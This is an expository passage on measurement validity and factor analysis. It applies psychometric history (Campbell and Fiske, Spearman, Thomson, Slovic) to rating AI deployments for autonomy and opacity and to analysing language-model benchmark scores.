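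F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the attribute, y for some amount of it and g for a group. F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know the amount of the attribute, knowing the group should not change what answers we expect. An item that rates agents as more autonomous the less often they ask questions would fail this condition. A customer service agent has to ask for order numbers and a coding agent does not, so the coding agent would look more autonomous even if the two were equal. Sühr and colleagues mainly discuss personality and intelligence tests that researchers give to language models. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. Their argument also applies to risk ratings. A rubric that works for chatbots needs new evidence before anyone uses it on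 agents that control machinery.

A fourth source of evidence is the relation between scores and other variables. Two measures of autonomy should agree (convergent evidence), and a measure of autonomy should differ from a measure of opacity (discriminant evidence). Ratings might also predict later events, such as the number of refunds a shop has to reverse. But testing such predictions requires good records of the events, which is particularly difficult for opacity. If nobody can tell why an agent acted, staff will probably miss some of its mistakes. The most opaque deployments could then have the fewest recorded incidents, and a good opacity rating would seem to predict safety.

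Consequences are the most disputed source of validity evidence. Suppose a company sends every agent at autonomy level 4 to an expensive outside audit. Product teams might respond by adding an employee who clicks "approve" on everything. Ratings would fall even though the agents behaved as before. Under the *Standards*, this counts against the rating's validity because the problem comes from the rubric, which records whether an approval step exists but not whether anyone reviews what they approve. If the audits merely delayed useful products, the delay would be a reason to reconsider the policy, but not evidence that the ratings were wrong. The claim that the audits reduce harm needs separate evidence, even if the ratings are accurate.

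### Measuring the rater by mistake

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a table for checking convergent and discriminant evidence together. It requires at least two traits and at least two methods of measuring each. They reasoned that every score is partly due to the trait and partly due to the method, and that nobody can separate the two using only one trait or only one method.

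Imagine that experts read the documents for 200 deployments and rate the autonomy and opacity of each. Researchers then calculate both traits again from system logs. They score autonomy as the share of actions that no human approved, and opacity as the share of actions that an auditor cannot trace to a cause. These correlations are invented:

| | Expert autonomy | Expert opacity | Log autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
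| Expert opacity | 0.65 | | |
| Log autonomy | 0.30 | 0.12 | |
| Log opacity | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in such a table. First, two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and 0.30 passes, though weakly. Second, that correlation should exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.12 here. Third, it should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and here the experts' ratings fail badly, with 0.30 against 0.65. Fourth, the correlations between traits should follow the same pattern whichever method is used, but this can only be checked with at least three traits.

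An expert's autonomy score for a deployment predicts the same expert's opacity score much better than it predicts autonomy in the logs. The likely reason is a halo effect, in which a general impression (here, perhaps, that a system seems dangerous) affects every rating. Campbell and Fiske credit the idea to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who in 1920 thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated 0.63.

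Autonomous systems might really be more opaque. The table allows a rough check of this if the two methods make unrelated errors and each measures both traits equally well. Expert ratings and logs correlate at 0.30 when they measure the same trait and at 0.12 when they measure different traits. The traits themselves therefore correlate at about 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40, which is too low to explain the correlation of 0.65.

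We can calculate the share of each influence if we also assume that the log scores correlate 0.75 with the true traits. The expert scores then correlate 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 with the traits, so the trait accounts for 0.40², or 16%, of the variance in an expert's scores. The real relation between autonomy and opacity contributes 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.064 to the correlation of 0.65, which leaves about 0.59 for the general impression. If the impression affects both ratings equally, it accounts for 59% of the variance in each, more than three times as much as the trait.

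The logs could instead be the worse measure if, for example, they miss approvals that staff give by phone. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the construct itself. A third method would help, such as an experiment that records what each agent does when no human answers.

Real tables can look worse than the invented one. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word test.

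Part of that gap comes from random error, because the word test's courtesy score had a reliability of only 0.28, and an unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It raises 0.13 to about 0.27, but it also raises 0.74 to about 0.91, so the problem remains. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original method for relying on uncorrected correlations and lacking formal statistical tests. It keeps the method's logic but measures each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimates correlations between the latent variables, and tests each of Campbell and Fiske's conditions.

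Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two reviewers who read the same vendor documents with the same rubric are using very similar methods, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability and only weak evidence that the rubric measures autonomy.

### From a vague concept to a number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to systems that generate text or images. It distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the background concept to things people can observe. The third level is the instruments, such as rubrics and classifiers, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

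For the refund agent, the background concept is autonomy in all its meanings. A shop could systematize it as the share of refund money paid out without a human approving it first. The instrument might be a query on the payment database, and the measurement might be 85%.

Keeping the levels apart helps people see what they disagree about. If one reviewer thinks that checking a tenth of refunds the next day reduces autonomy and another thinks only prior approval does, they disagree about the definition. A lawyer, a customer or a shop assistant can join that discussion without knowing how to query a database. If the reviewers accept the same definition but get 85% and 70%, one of their instruments is probably faulty.

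Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both relied on crowdworkers and defined stereotypes only broadly, so each worker had to decide whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. Reviewers of AI deployments face the same difficulty when a rubric sends "critical decisions" to a human without defining "critical". *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes a related complaint about AI evaluation in general, and adds that the mathematical tools of risk analysis require variables whose type of scale is known.

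Wallach and colleagues propose seven "lenses" for checking an instrument. Four are content, convergent, discriminant and consequential validity, which largely overlap with the *Standards*. Face validity is whether the definition and results look reasonable, which they consider subjective and in need of other support. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores confirm something already known about the concept, and predictive validity is whether the scores predict related events outside the concept. Wallach and colleagues follow Messick in including consequences, and so disagree with Borsboom and colleagues. They acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but say that high-stakes uses need more.

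### Two frameworks from 2026

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) uses seven dimensions, including action autonomy, risk ownership and data surface, to describe the teams that build and run AI systems. Each dimension has three values, for conventional, hybrid and "AI-native" teams. Iyer says that three independent sources support the scheme's construct validity. One is a set of published risk catalogues that cover most of the same kinds of failure. Another is an existing benchmark of risks from agents' tools, but elsewhere in the paper Iyer says that this material comes from Iyer's own preprints, which makes it a poor independent check.

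The third source is a panel of three senior engineering managers. They said whether they recognised the dimensions in their own teams, whether they could tell the three types of team apart, and whether 20 failure scenarios were plausible. Of their 94 ratings, 90 were positive, but all three managers chose the same rating on only 11 of 33 items.

This is evidence about content, close to what Wallach and colleagues call face validity. It suggests that the categories make sense to people who do the work. But recognising categories doesn't show that they measure anything real, since many people also recognise their friends' characters in star signs. The managers did not score teams on the dimensions, so there are no scores to compare with logs, incidents or another rater's judgment.

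One manager failed to recognise two of the framework's dimensions, including action autonomy. That manager's team keeps humans in the loop, and Iyer takes the result as consistent with the framework, since people may recognise autonomy only after they have shipped autonomous systems. That may be true, but Iyer would also have counted unanimous recognition as support. The test therefore did not put the framework in "grave danger" of failing, which Sühr and colleagues, borrowing Meehl's phrase, expect of a good test.

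Iyer also defends the discriminant validity of the dimensions without data, arguing that risk ownership and escalation triggers are distinct because a team could have clear owners and no working alarms. This shows that the two ideas differ, but not that ratings of them would differ, which is what Campbell and Fiske's table tests. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation". Iyer is more careful about the panel, calling it supporting rather than confirmatory evidence.

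*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores real systems on seven dimensions, including social agency and goal formation, with levels from 0 to 5. Each system gets an Active score for what it does during a user's task and an Ambient score for what it does when idle. To reach Level 4 in the Ambient band, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether any activity continues.

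Presgraves rated six systems. Airi, a companion AI that Presgraves also developed, has the highest averages, with 3.71 Active and 3.86 Ambient. The runner-up, Hermes Agent, has 2.43 and 1.86. Presgraves rated Airi after about eleven months of direct use, while the other five scores rest mainly on public documentation. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of Airi's lead comes from its design, the rater's stake in it or the method of assessment.

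The individual dimensions have the same problem. In the Active scores, any evidence of a trait common to social and creative agency depends on one system, Airi, which its own developer rated. The two scores correlate 0.89 across the six systems, but the other five all have a 1 for social agency.

Much of Airi's Ambient lead also depends on a definition. Airi wakes up on a timer. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time and that Airi's internal state determines what it does, so the activity counts as self-directed. Presgraves says a rater who disagreed would cap the affected dimensions at level 2. Capping all six of Airi's level 4 Ambient scores would reduce its average from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's. The finding that only Airi scores higher when idle than when active depends on a change to one score. Nine days after rescoring all six systems, Presgraves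 raised one of Airi's Ambient scores from 3 to 4. Before that change, Airi's idle and active averages were both 3.71.

Presgraves discloses nearly all of this. He describes the scores as provisional judgments by a single rater, with unknown inter-rater reliability, and warns that the averages assume equal gaps between levels. Presgraves also calls the scale a descriptive framework that is not yet a fully validated instrument. Other frameworks could copy the way the paper justifies each score, which is to quote the test that the system met, list the evidence and explain why the system did not reach the next level. This lets another rater find the exact step at which they disagree. Somebody without a stake in Airi would have to rate all six systems from the same kind of evidence to find out how much of Airi's lead is due to the system itself.

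## Does finding a factor show that something real lies behind it?

Presgraves chose seven dimensions and rated six systems on them. With data on hundreds of systems, a researcher can instead compute dimensions from the correlations among indicators. Psychologists have done this with tests of ability since 1904. They call the method factor analysis and each computed dimension a factor. They still disagree about whether a factor causes the test scores or only summarises them.

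### How researchers compute factors

Analysts usually start with a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of indicators. It has 1s on the diagonal because every indicator correlates perfectly with itself. An example is the matrix for the four indicators of autonomy from the agents' logs, with their made-up loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

The researcher looks for the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most from agent to agent, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this example the eigenvalues are 2.27, 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43. Apart from rounding, they add up to 4, the number of indicators. If the indicators were unrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1.

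Next the researcher decides how many factors to keep. Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which gives one factor here. But in any sample, unrelated indicators correlate slightly by chance, and this pushes some eigenvalues above 1. In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed a stricter method called parallel analysis. The researcher generates many sets of random data with the same number of cases and indicators as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in the random data. If 60 systems took 44 unrelated tests, a standard formula for random matrices predicts about 18 eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule would keep about 18 factors that reflect only chance.

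The weighted sums described so far are principal components, which people often confuse with factors. A component summarises all the variance in the indicators, including their errors, whereas a factor accounts only for the variance that the indicators share. One way to estimate factors is principal axis factoring, in which a researcher replaces the 1s on the diagonal with estimates of each indicator's shared variance and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. In the example, this method recovers the true loadings, and the factor accounts for 44% of the variance. The first principal component of the same data has loadings of 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65 and accounts for 57%.

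### Why the axes can turn

With two or more factors, the researcher also has to choose the axes. These are two sets of loadings for four invented school tests:

| Test | General ability | Words rather than numbers | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
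| Geometry | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

To predict the correlation between two tests from uncorrelated factors, one multiplies the tests' loadings on each factor and adds the products. If the factors are general ability and a leaning towards words, the predicted correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 between vocabulary and reading, and 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40 between vocabulary and algebra. Using verbal and mathematical ability as the factors instead gives the same predictions for every pair of tests.

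Turning the axes by 45 degrees converts one description into the other, just as a map could use north-east and north-west instead of north and east without moving any town. Every rotation fits equally well, so no amount of data on these four tests can show which pair of axes is right. Researchers therefore choose by some other standard. A popular procedure, Varimax, rotates the axes to make each loading either large or close to zero, as far as possible. This makes the factors easier to name, but it does not make them more likely to be causes.

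A single factor cannot rotate, although its sign can flip. The argument about whether one factor has one cause is therefore a separate matter.

### Spearman's g and Thomson's dice

The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one test tended to do well on others. He explained this by a general factor, which he called g, and abilities specific to each test. If he was right, the correlations in any two columns of the correlation matrix should have a constant ratio. This is another form of the matching products that a single latent variable implies, and Spearman called the pattern a hierarchy. He concluded that group factors, which affect some tests but not others, could not produce a hierarchy, because tests in the same group would correlate highly and tests in different groups would hardly correlate.

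Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this conclusion assumes the groups do not overlap. He built a counterexample from ten "tests" that drew on 145 dice. 109 dice counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five, so no die counted towards all ten. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys, and added up the dice for each test. He then applied Spearman's own criterion, the average correlation between columns after correction for sampling error. The dice gave 1.04, compared with 1 for a perfect hierarchy.

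The experiment was small, because only four pairs of columns were reliable enough to be included under Spearman's rules. The calculation behind it is stronger, because the theoretical correlations differed on average by only 0.016 from those of a similar set of tests with a real general factor. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that if it could meet Spearman's criterion, then meeting the criterion cannot prove that a general factor exists. He thought the mathematics left the question of whether general ability exists "entirely open".

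Thomson later found a version that needs no careful arrangement. Imagine that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent causes, which he called bonds. They might be genes, habits or pieces of knowledge. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds it draws on. Four tests draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. The first two will have about 0.64 × 0.49 = 31.36% of all the bonds in common. To get the expected correlation, one divides this overlap by the square root of the product of the two shares, which is 0.56:

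| Shares of the bonds | Expected overlap | Square root of the product | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% and 49% | 0.3136 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 64% and 36% | 0.2304 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 64% and 25% | 0.1600 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 49% and 36% | 0.1764 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 49% and 25% | 0.1225 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 36% and 25% | 0.0900 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A single cause with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would produce exactly these correlations. All three products are 0.168, as they were for the autonomy indicators. So a set of indicators can pass that test perfectly even when thousands of unrelated causes produce the correlations.

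### Are bonds just g in small pieces?

Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman against Thomson, who claimed that the laws of chance alone produce the hierarchy. Tredoux argues that the hierarchy comes mostly from two of Thomson's assumptions. The first is that any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. The second is "richness", the share of bonds that a test draws on, which Tredoux argues is the same thing as the g loading. Tredoux also doubts that minds work this way. The steps in a hard problem depend on one another and must be coordinated, so a person cannot solve it simply by adding more independent bonds.

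The first point is arithmetically correct. If we add up all the bonds in a person's mind, the total correlates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four tests, just as g would. Eysenck (1987) cites a similar interpretation, in which g is a hypothetical test that "requires all the components of the mind". But the total is an index, and nothing in Thomson's model is a single cause that someone could raise or lower. A teacher who strengthened one bond would improve only the tests that draw on it. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of the bonds model, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works.

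Evidence from outside the correlation matrix might still favour one of them. Eysenck, who defended g, reasoned that if the bonds model were right, tests that need more bonds should have higher g loadings. According to Tredoux, he thought people's reaction times on very simple tasks made the model unlikely. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought the model was too vague to refute. Both criticisms have some force because nobody can count bonds, so a researcher can always say afterwards that a test with a high loading must have needed many.

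### Thurstone's abilities and Gould's objection

In the 1930s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone also challenged g, using a different method. He rotated the axes until each test loaded mainly on a few factors. This gave him about seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number and spatial ability, and no general factor.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man* that if rotating the axes can make g disappear, g cannot be a thing in the head, and psychologists who treat it as one are guilty of reification. He added that positive correlations need not have an interesting common cause. For example, his age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese were strongly correlated because all three had risen over the years.

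The argument from rotation is weaker than it looks. Rotating the axes in the table of school tests removed the general factor, but vocabulary still correlated 0.40 with algebra. The rotated factors account for this by letting each ability affect all four tests. If each test can depend on only one ability, the two abilities have to correlate, at 0.40 ÷ 0.58 = 0.69. An obvious explanation for that correlation is a general factor behind both abilities. Thurstone later allowed his primary abilities to correlate and accepted that a general factor could lie behind them.

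John Carroll, an American psychologist, made the most extensive case for such a hierarchy. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and placed g at the top, about eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. Jensen and other defenders of g rejected the charge of reification, arguing that scientists often propose causes they cannot see and that g is justified because scores on it predict success at school and at work.

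Carroll's survey shows that the pattern is common, which is good evidence against the view that g depends on one odd collection of tests. It does not rule out Thomson's explanation, because his model produces the same pattern every time. Successful prediction does not rule it out either, because the total of a person's bonds would predict school results just as well. Gould was right that a factor alone does not establish a cause, but Thomson had given a better reason for this 65 years earlier.

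### Abilities that help one another

Spearman's and Thomson's models both explain the correlations by something the tests share. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) instead proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words. This model, called mutualism, is a network model, like the one in which fatigue leads to insomnia.

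In their model each ability grows until it reaches a level that depends on its own resources and on the other abilities. For two abilities, the final levels satisfy a pair of equations:

vocabulary = own resources + m × reading

reading = own resources + m × vocabulary

Here m is how strongly vocabulary and reading help each other. If the two kinds of resources are uncorrelated and vary equally across children, solving the equations gives a correlation between vocabulary and reading of 2m ÷ (1 + m²). When m is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though the resources are uncorrelated. When many abilities all help one another, every correlation is positive, and a factor analysis can find a general factor.

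Unlike the other models, mutualism predicts that extra vocabulary lessons will improve reading later on. If development starts from unrelated resources, it also predicts that vocabulary and reading will be less correlated in young children than in older ones. Scores from a single day cannot test either prediction.

### A test that can reject a common cause

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, showed how to test the causal claim with information from outside the set of indicators. They point out that a one-factor model can fit the correlations well even if the indicators, rather than the factor, affect later events. The causal claim is stronger because it requires that the indicators affect nothing else and that anything that affects them does so through the factor.

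Under that reading, any outside variable has to be related to the indicators in proportion to their loadings. For two groups of agents and any indicators i and j, the rule is:

(difference in i between the groups) ÷ (loading of i) = (difference in j) ÷ (loading of j)

If an update raises agents' autonomy by half a standard deviation, the four log indicators should rise in proportion to their loadings, by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. Dividing each rise by the indicator's loading then gives 0.5. If the update only makes agents ask for instructions less often, one quotient is positive and the other three are zero, so the update did not act through a common cause of all four. The same test applies to groups compared outside an experiment. The indicators' associations with an outcome must also be proportional to their loadings, even if those associations arise because a third variable affects both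 the factor and the outcome.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-statement questionnaire that tens of thousands of papers have cited. It has high reliability, and one factor accounts for much of the variance. In an American study of 12,998 people, those who scored in the top third were 26% less likely to die within four years than those in the bottom third, after adjustment for health, income and many other variables. When researchers analysed the statements separately, four had similar associations with survival, with reductions in the risk of death of between 15% and 28%. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was associated with a reduction of only 2%.

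The formal test compares the quotients for all five statements at once. If one factor were responsible, the test statistic would average about 4, and the probability of a value as high as the observed 57 would be about one in a hundred billion. This version relies on estimates of the loadings, which could be wrong if some errors correlate. A second version avoids those estimates by using an outside variable with at least three values. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt combined survival with earlier physical exercise to make four groups, and this test also rejected a single causal factor.

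The scale may still be useful as a summary of how people see their lives. Rejecting the model with a single latent variable does not show which model is right. The statements, or what lies behind each of them, might affect survival separately, or there might be several latent variables. Removing the fifth statement could make the other four's associations with mortality consistent with a single latent variable, but their associations with some other outcome might still be inconsistent with one.

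Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would want a scale to pass with many outcomes and treatments before anyone relied on the causal reading, and even then they would not call it proof. Thomson's bonds model, for example, can pass. If a treatment strengthens every bond by the same small amount, the four scores rise in the ratio 64:49:36:25. Their standard deviations are in the ratio 8:7:6:5, so the rises measured in standard deviations are also in the ratio 8:7:6:5. This is the ratio of the loadings, so the model passes. Only a treatment that affects some bonds more than others could make it fail.

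### One factor or eight in language models

Researchers now apply factor analysis to AI systems, using language models instead of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of school tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, coding and competition mathematics. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which had loadings from 0.77 to 0.94 and accounted for 75% of the variance. They take this as strong evidence of a general capability.

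In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. They gave the factors names such as "General NLU" (everyday language understanding), "Domain QA" (expert factual questions) and "Social / Ethical Judgment".

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variance, neither of which compares the factors with noise. Their dataset is the same size as the random one above, in which Kaiser's rule kept 18 factors. Real tasks overlap, so chance would produce fewer than 18 here, but some of the eight could still be weak. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variance in any task. Maimon and colleagues also treat their factors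 as uncorrelated and recommend rotations like Varimax, which tend to divide a general factor among several axes, as happened with the school tests.

Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random in five separate runs, and all eight factors reappeared with little change. This supports the factors because it makes them unlikely to depend on a few unusual models, although any two of the reduced samples share many models. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number, and they use "skill" only to describe a dimension in the scores.

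They also compared factors with principal components, using human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The average of the eight factor scores predicted the Arena ranking of 13 models better than the components did (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.28), but worse than the plain average of the task scores (0.86).

### What else can make a factor

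The choice of tasks has a large influence on the factors. If a collection has only one test of reading long documents, whatever is peculiar to that test counts as error, but eight such tests can form a factor of their own. In the analysis by Maimon and colleagues, the strongest tasks on the long-document factor mostly require written answers, which a language model graded. The strongest tasks on the everyday language factor are mostly classification tasks, scored with ordinary accuracy measures. Part of the split between the two factors might therefore come from the grading method, much as experts' general impressions can affect all their ratings.

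A single factor can miss some differences between models. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but if the original analysis had included several tests of this kind, a second factor might well have appeared.

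Related models are another problem. Developers often make new models by fine-tuning an existing one (giving it some extra training) or by merging several. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that many are variants of a few base models, so they are not independent observations. For example, a sample might contain 50 variants of one base model and 50 of another. If the first family is better at both coding and law by two standard deviations, but the two skills are unrelated within each family, coding and law will correlate 0.5 across all 100 models. Parallel analysis would treat this correlation as evidence from 100 models, although it comes from a single difference between two base models.

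Model size can also produce a general factor. Hardy and colleagues found one across six benchmarks, and models' scores on it rose strongly with their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger models also usually get more data and computing power, and newer ones benefit from better methods, so scores on very different tasks can rise together, just as Gould's age and the price of cheese did. If two benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.64 across all models and not at all among models of the same size. A researcher who compares only the largest models may therefore find several factors where a wider sample gives one.

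If model size explains most of the general factor, the scores have a real common cause, but that cause is partly a setting that a developer can look up. Calling it "general intelligence" would make a claim about how the models work that the correlations don't support.

Even a good fit is limited evidence that a factor is real. Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, so that a "mathematics" factor might include questions about following instructions, and some of their more flexible models still fitted well. Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, raises a related doubt about one-factor models. Researchers usually check whether such a model reproduces the correlations, but not whether it reproduces the answers. In 200 public datasets, how well a model reproduced the correlations was only weakly related to how well it reproduced the answers, especially answers not used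 to fit it.

The leaderboard data also give a reason to reject the simplest causal reading, in which a single capability is responsible for everything the benchmarks share with the outside world. Hardy and colleagues found that models trained on examples of how to follow requests (instruction tuning) did much better on the part of the score specific to an instruction-following benchmark. They scored slightly lower on the general factor and tended to do worse on the part specific to a test of reasoning about stories, though that last relation was less stable. A single cause with positive loadings cannot raise one score and lower another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test detects this kind of mismatch, but Hardy and colleagues did not run it.

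A developer could test these explanations by training several copies of one model, giving half of them extra practice in mathematics, and then testing all of them on coding, law and visual puzzles. If the practice raised a general capability, the score on each test should rise in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. If it strengthened a few of Thomson's bonds, only the tasks that use those bonds should improve. Under mutualism, the gains in other subjects should grow as training continues.

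## What did earlier two-axis maps of technological risk find?

Researchers made two influential maps of dangerous technologies, each with two axes. In 1978, a group of psychologists in Oregon computed their axes from a large set of people's ratings and then had to decide what the axes meant. The American sociologist Charles Perrow took his axes from a theory of why accidents happen, which he published in 1984. He knew what they meant but had no established way to measure them.

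### Dread and unknown risk

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 people (members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands) to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether people can control it through skill, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

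The researchers averaged the ratings across people, leaving nine averages for each hazard, and looked for the main components. The first accounted for 59% of the variance and the second for 21%. The researchers named these components "technological risk" and "severity", but the better-known names, "unknown risk" and "dread risk", came from their later work. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

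In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that similar factors appeared with 18 characteristics instead of nine, with more varied lists of hazards, and with experts as well as laypeople. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

A hazard's place on the map predicts other reactions to it. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how much of a warning of worse to come an accident that killed one or two people would be. The average answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with a combination of the two. This helps explain why the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania transformed the nuclear industry even though it caused no immediate deaths.

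### The same map, turned

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with the same hazards and scales and 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Two components again described the average ratings well, but they now accounted for 47% and 37% of the variance. Fox-Glassman and Weber conclude that dread has gained influence, perhaps because of 24-hour news, and that it now includes lack of choice and lack of control.

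Most of the change has a simpler explanation. Neither study rotated its published axes, so the first axis in each points in the direction where the averages vary most. The table gives each scale's loading on the unknown axis and then on the dread axis. The middle column shows the 1978 loadings with both axes turned by 40 degrees.

| High end of the scale | 1978 | 1978, turned by 40° | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
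| Involuntary | 0.89, 0.03 | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88, −0.39 | 0.92, 0.27 | 0.98, 0.03 |
| Controllable | −0.83, −0.24 | −0.48, −0.72 | −0.34, −0.88 |
| Dreaded | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.13, 0.89 | −0.20, 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11, 0.91 | −0.50, 0.77 | −0.70, 0.67 |

Across all nine scales, rotating the axes removes more than 80% of the squared differences between the two studies. It also changes the 1978 split of the variance from 59% and 21% to about 42% and 37%. The rotation can therefore explain most of dread's apparent gain without reference to the news.

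A hazard's position on the map can change because the axes have rotated, even if nobody has changed their mind about it. Nuclear power stood out on both axes in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk, which Fox-Glassman and Weber call the most dramatic difference between the two maps. The rotation would move a hazard from two standard deviations above average on both old axes to only about 0.2 above average on the first new axis and 2.8 on the second. People may really have become more used to nuclear power, but its drop in rank is poor evidence of that. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that the samples are too small for a numerical comparison.

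The position of the axes even affects whether unknown risks seem riskier. On the 2013 axes, perceived risk rose about equally with how much people dreaded a hazard and how well known it was. Rotating the axes back by 40 degrees leaves unknown risk with almost no effect, and the dread axis then accounts for more than 95% of the variance in perceived risk that the two axes explain together.

The finding that two dimensions are enough to describe these averages has held up well for 35 years, but the particular pair of dimensions has not. The reason is the same one that made it impossible to tell from the school test scores whether the two abilities were verbal and mathematical or some other pair. A team that found two factors in ratings of AI deployments would also struggle to show that they were autonomy and opacity rather than two mixtures of them.

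### What averaging hides

All these percentages describe averages. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005) point out in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* that most studies averaged their data before analysing them, so those studies cannot show whether the model neglects differences between people.

People agreed rather little. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures how similarly a group ranks a list, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For dread in 2013 it was 0.28, so two people's rankings correlated at about 0.27 on average. But averages over 75 such people are very stable, and those from another 75 like them would correlate with the first set at about 0.97. Averaging makes the relations between scales look much stronger than they are in individual answers. The averages for dread and fatality correlated at 0.75, while one person's dread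 ratings would typically correlate at only about 0.24 with another person's fatality ratings.

Slovic and colleagues analyzed both average and individual ratings of the same 30 hazards by 95 laypeople. They first averaged people's ratings of each hazard and correlated those averages across hazards. Then they took one hazard at a time and tested whether people who rated it higher on a characteristic such as dread also thought it riskier.

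| Correlation with perceived risk | Across hazards, using averages | Across people, mean for one hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |
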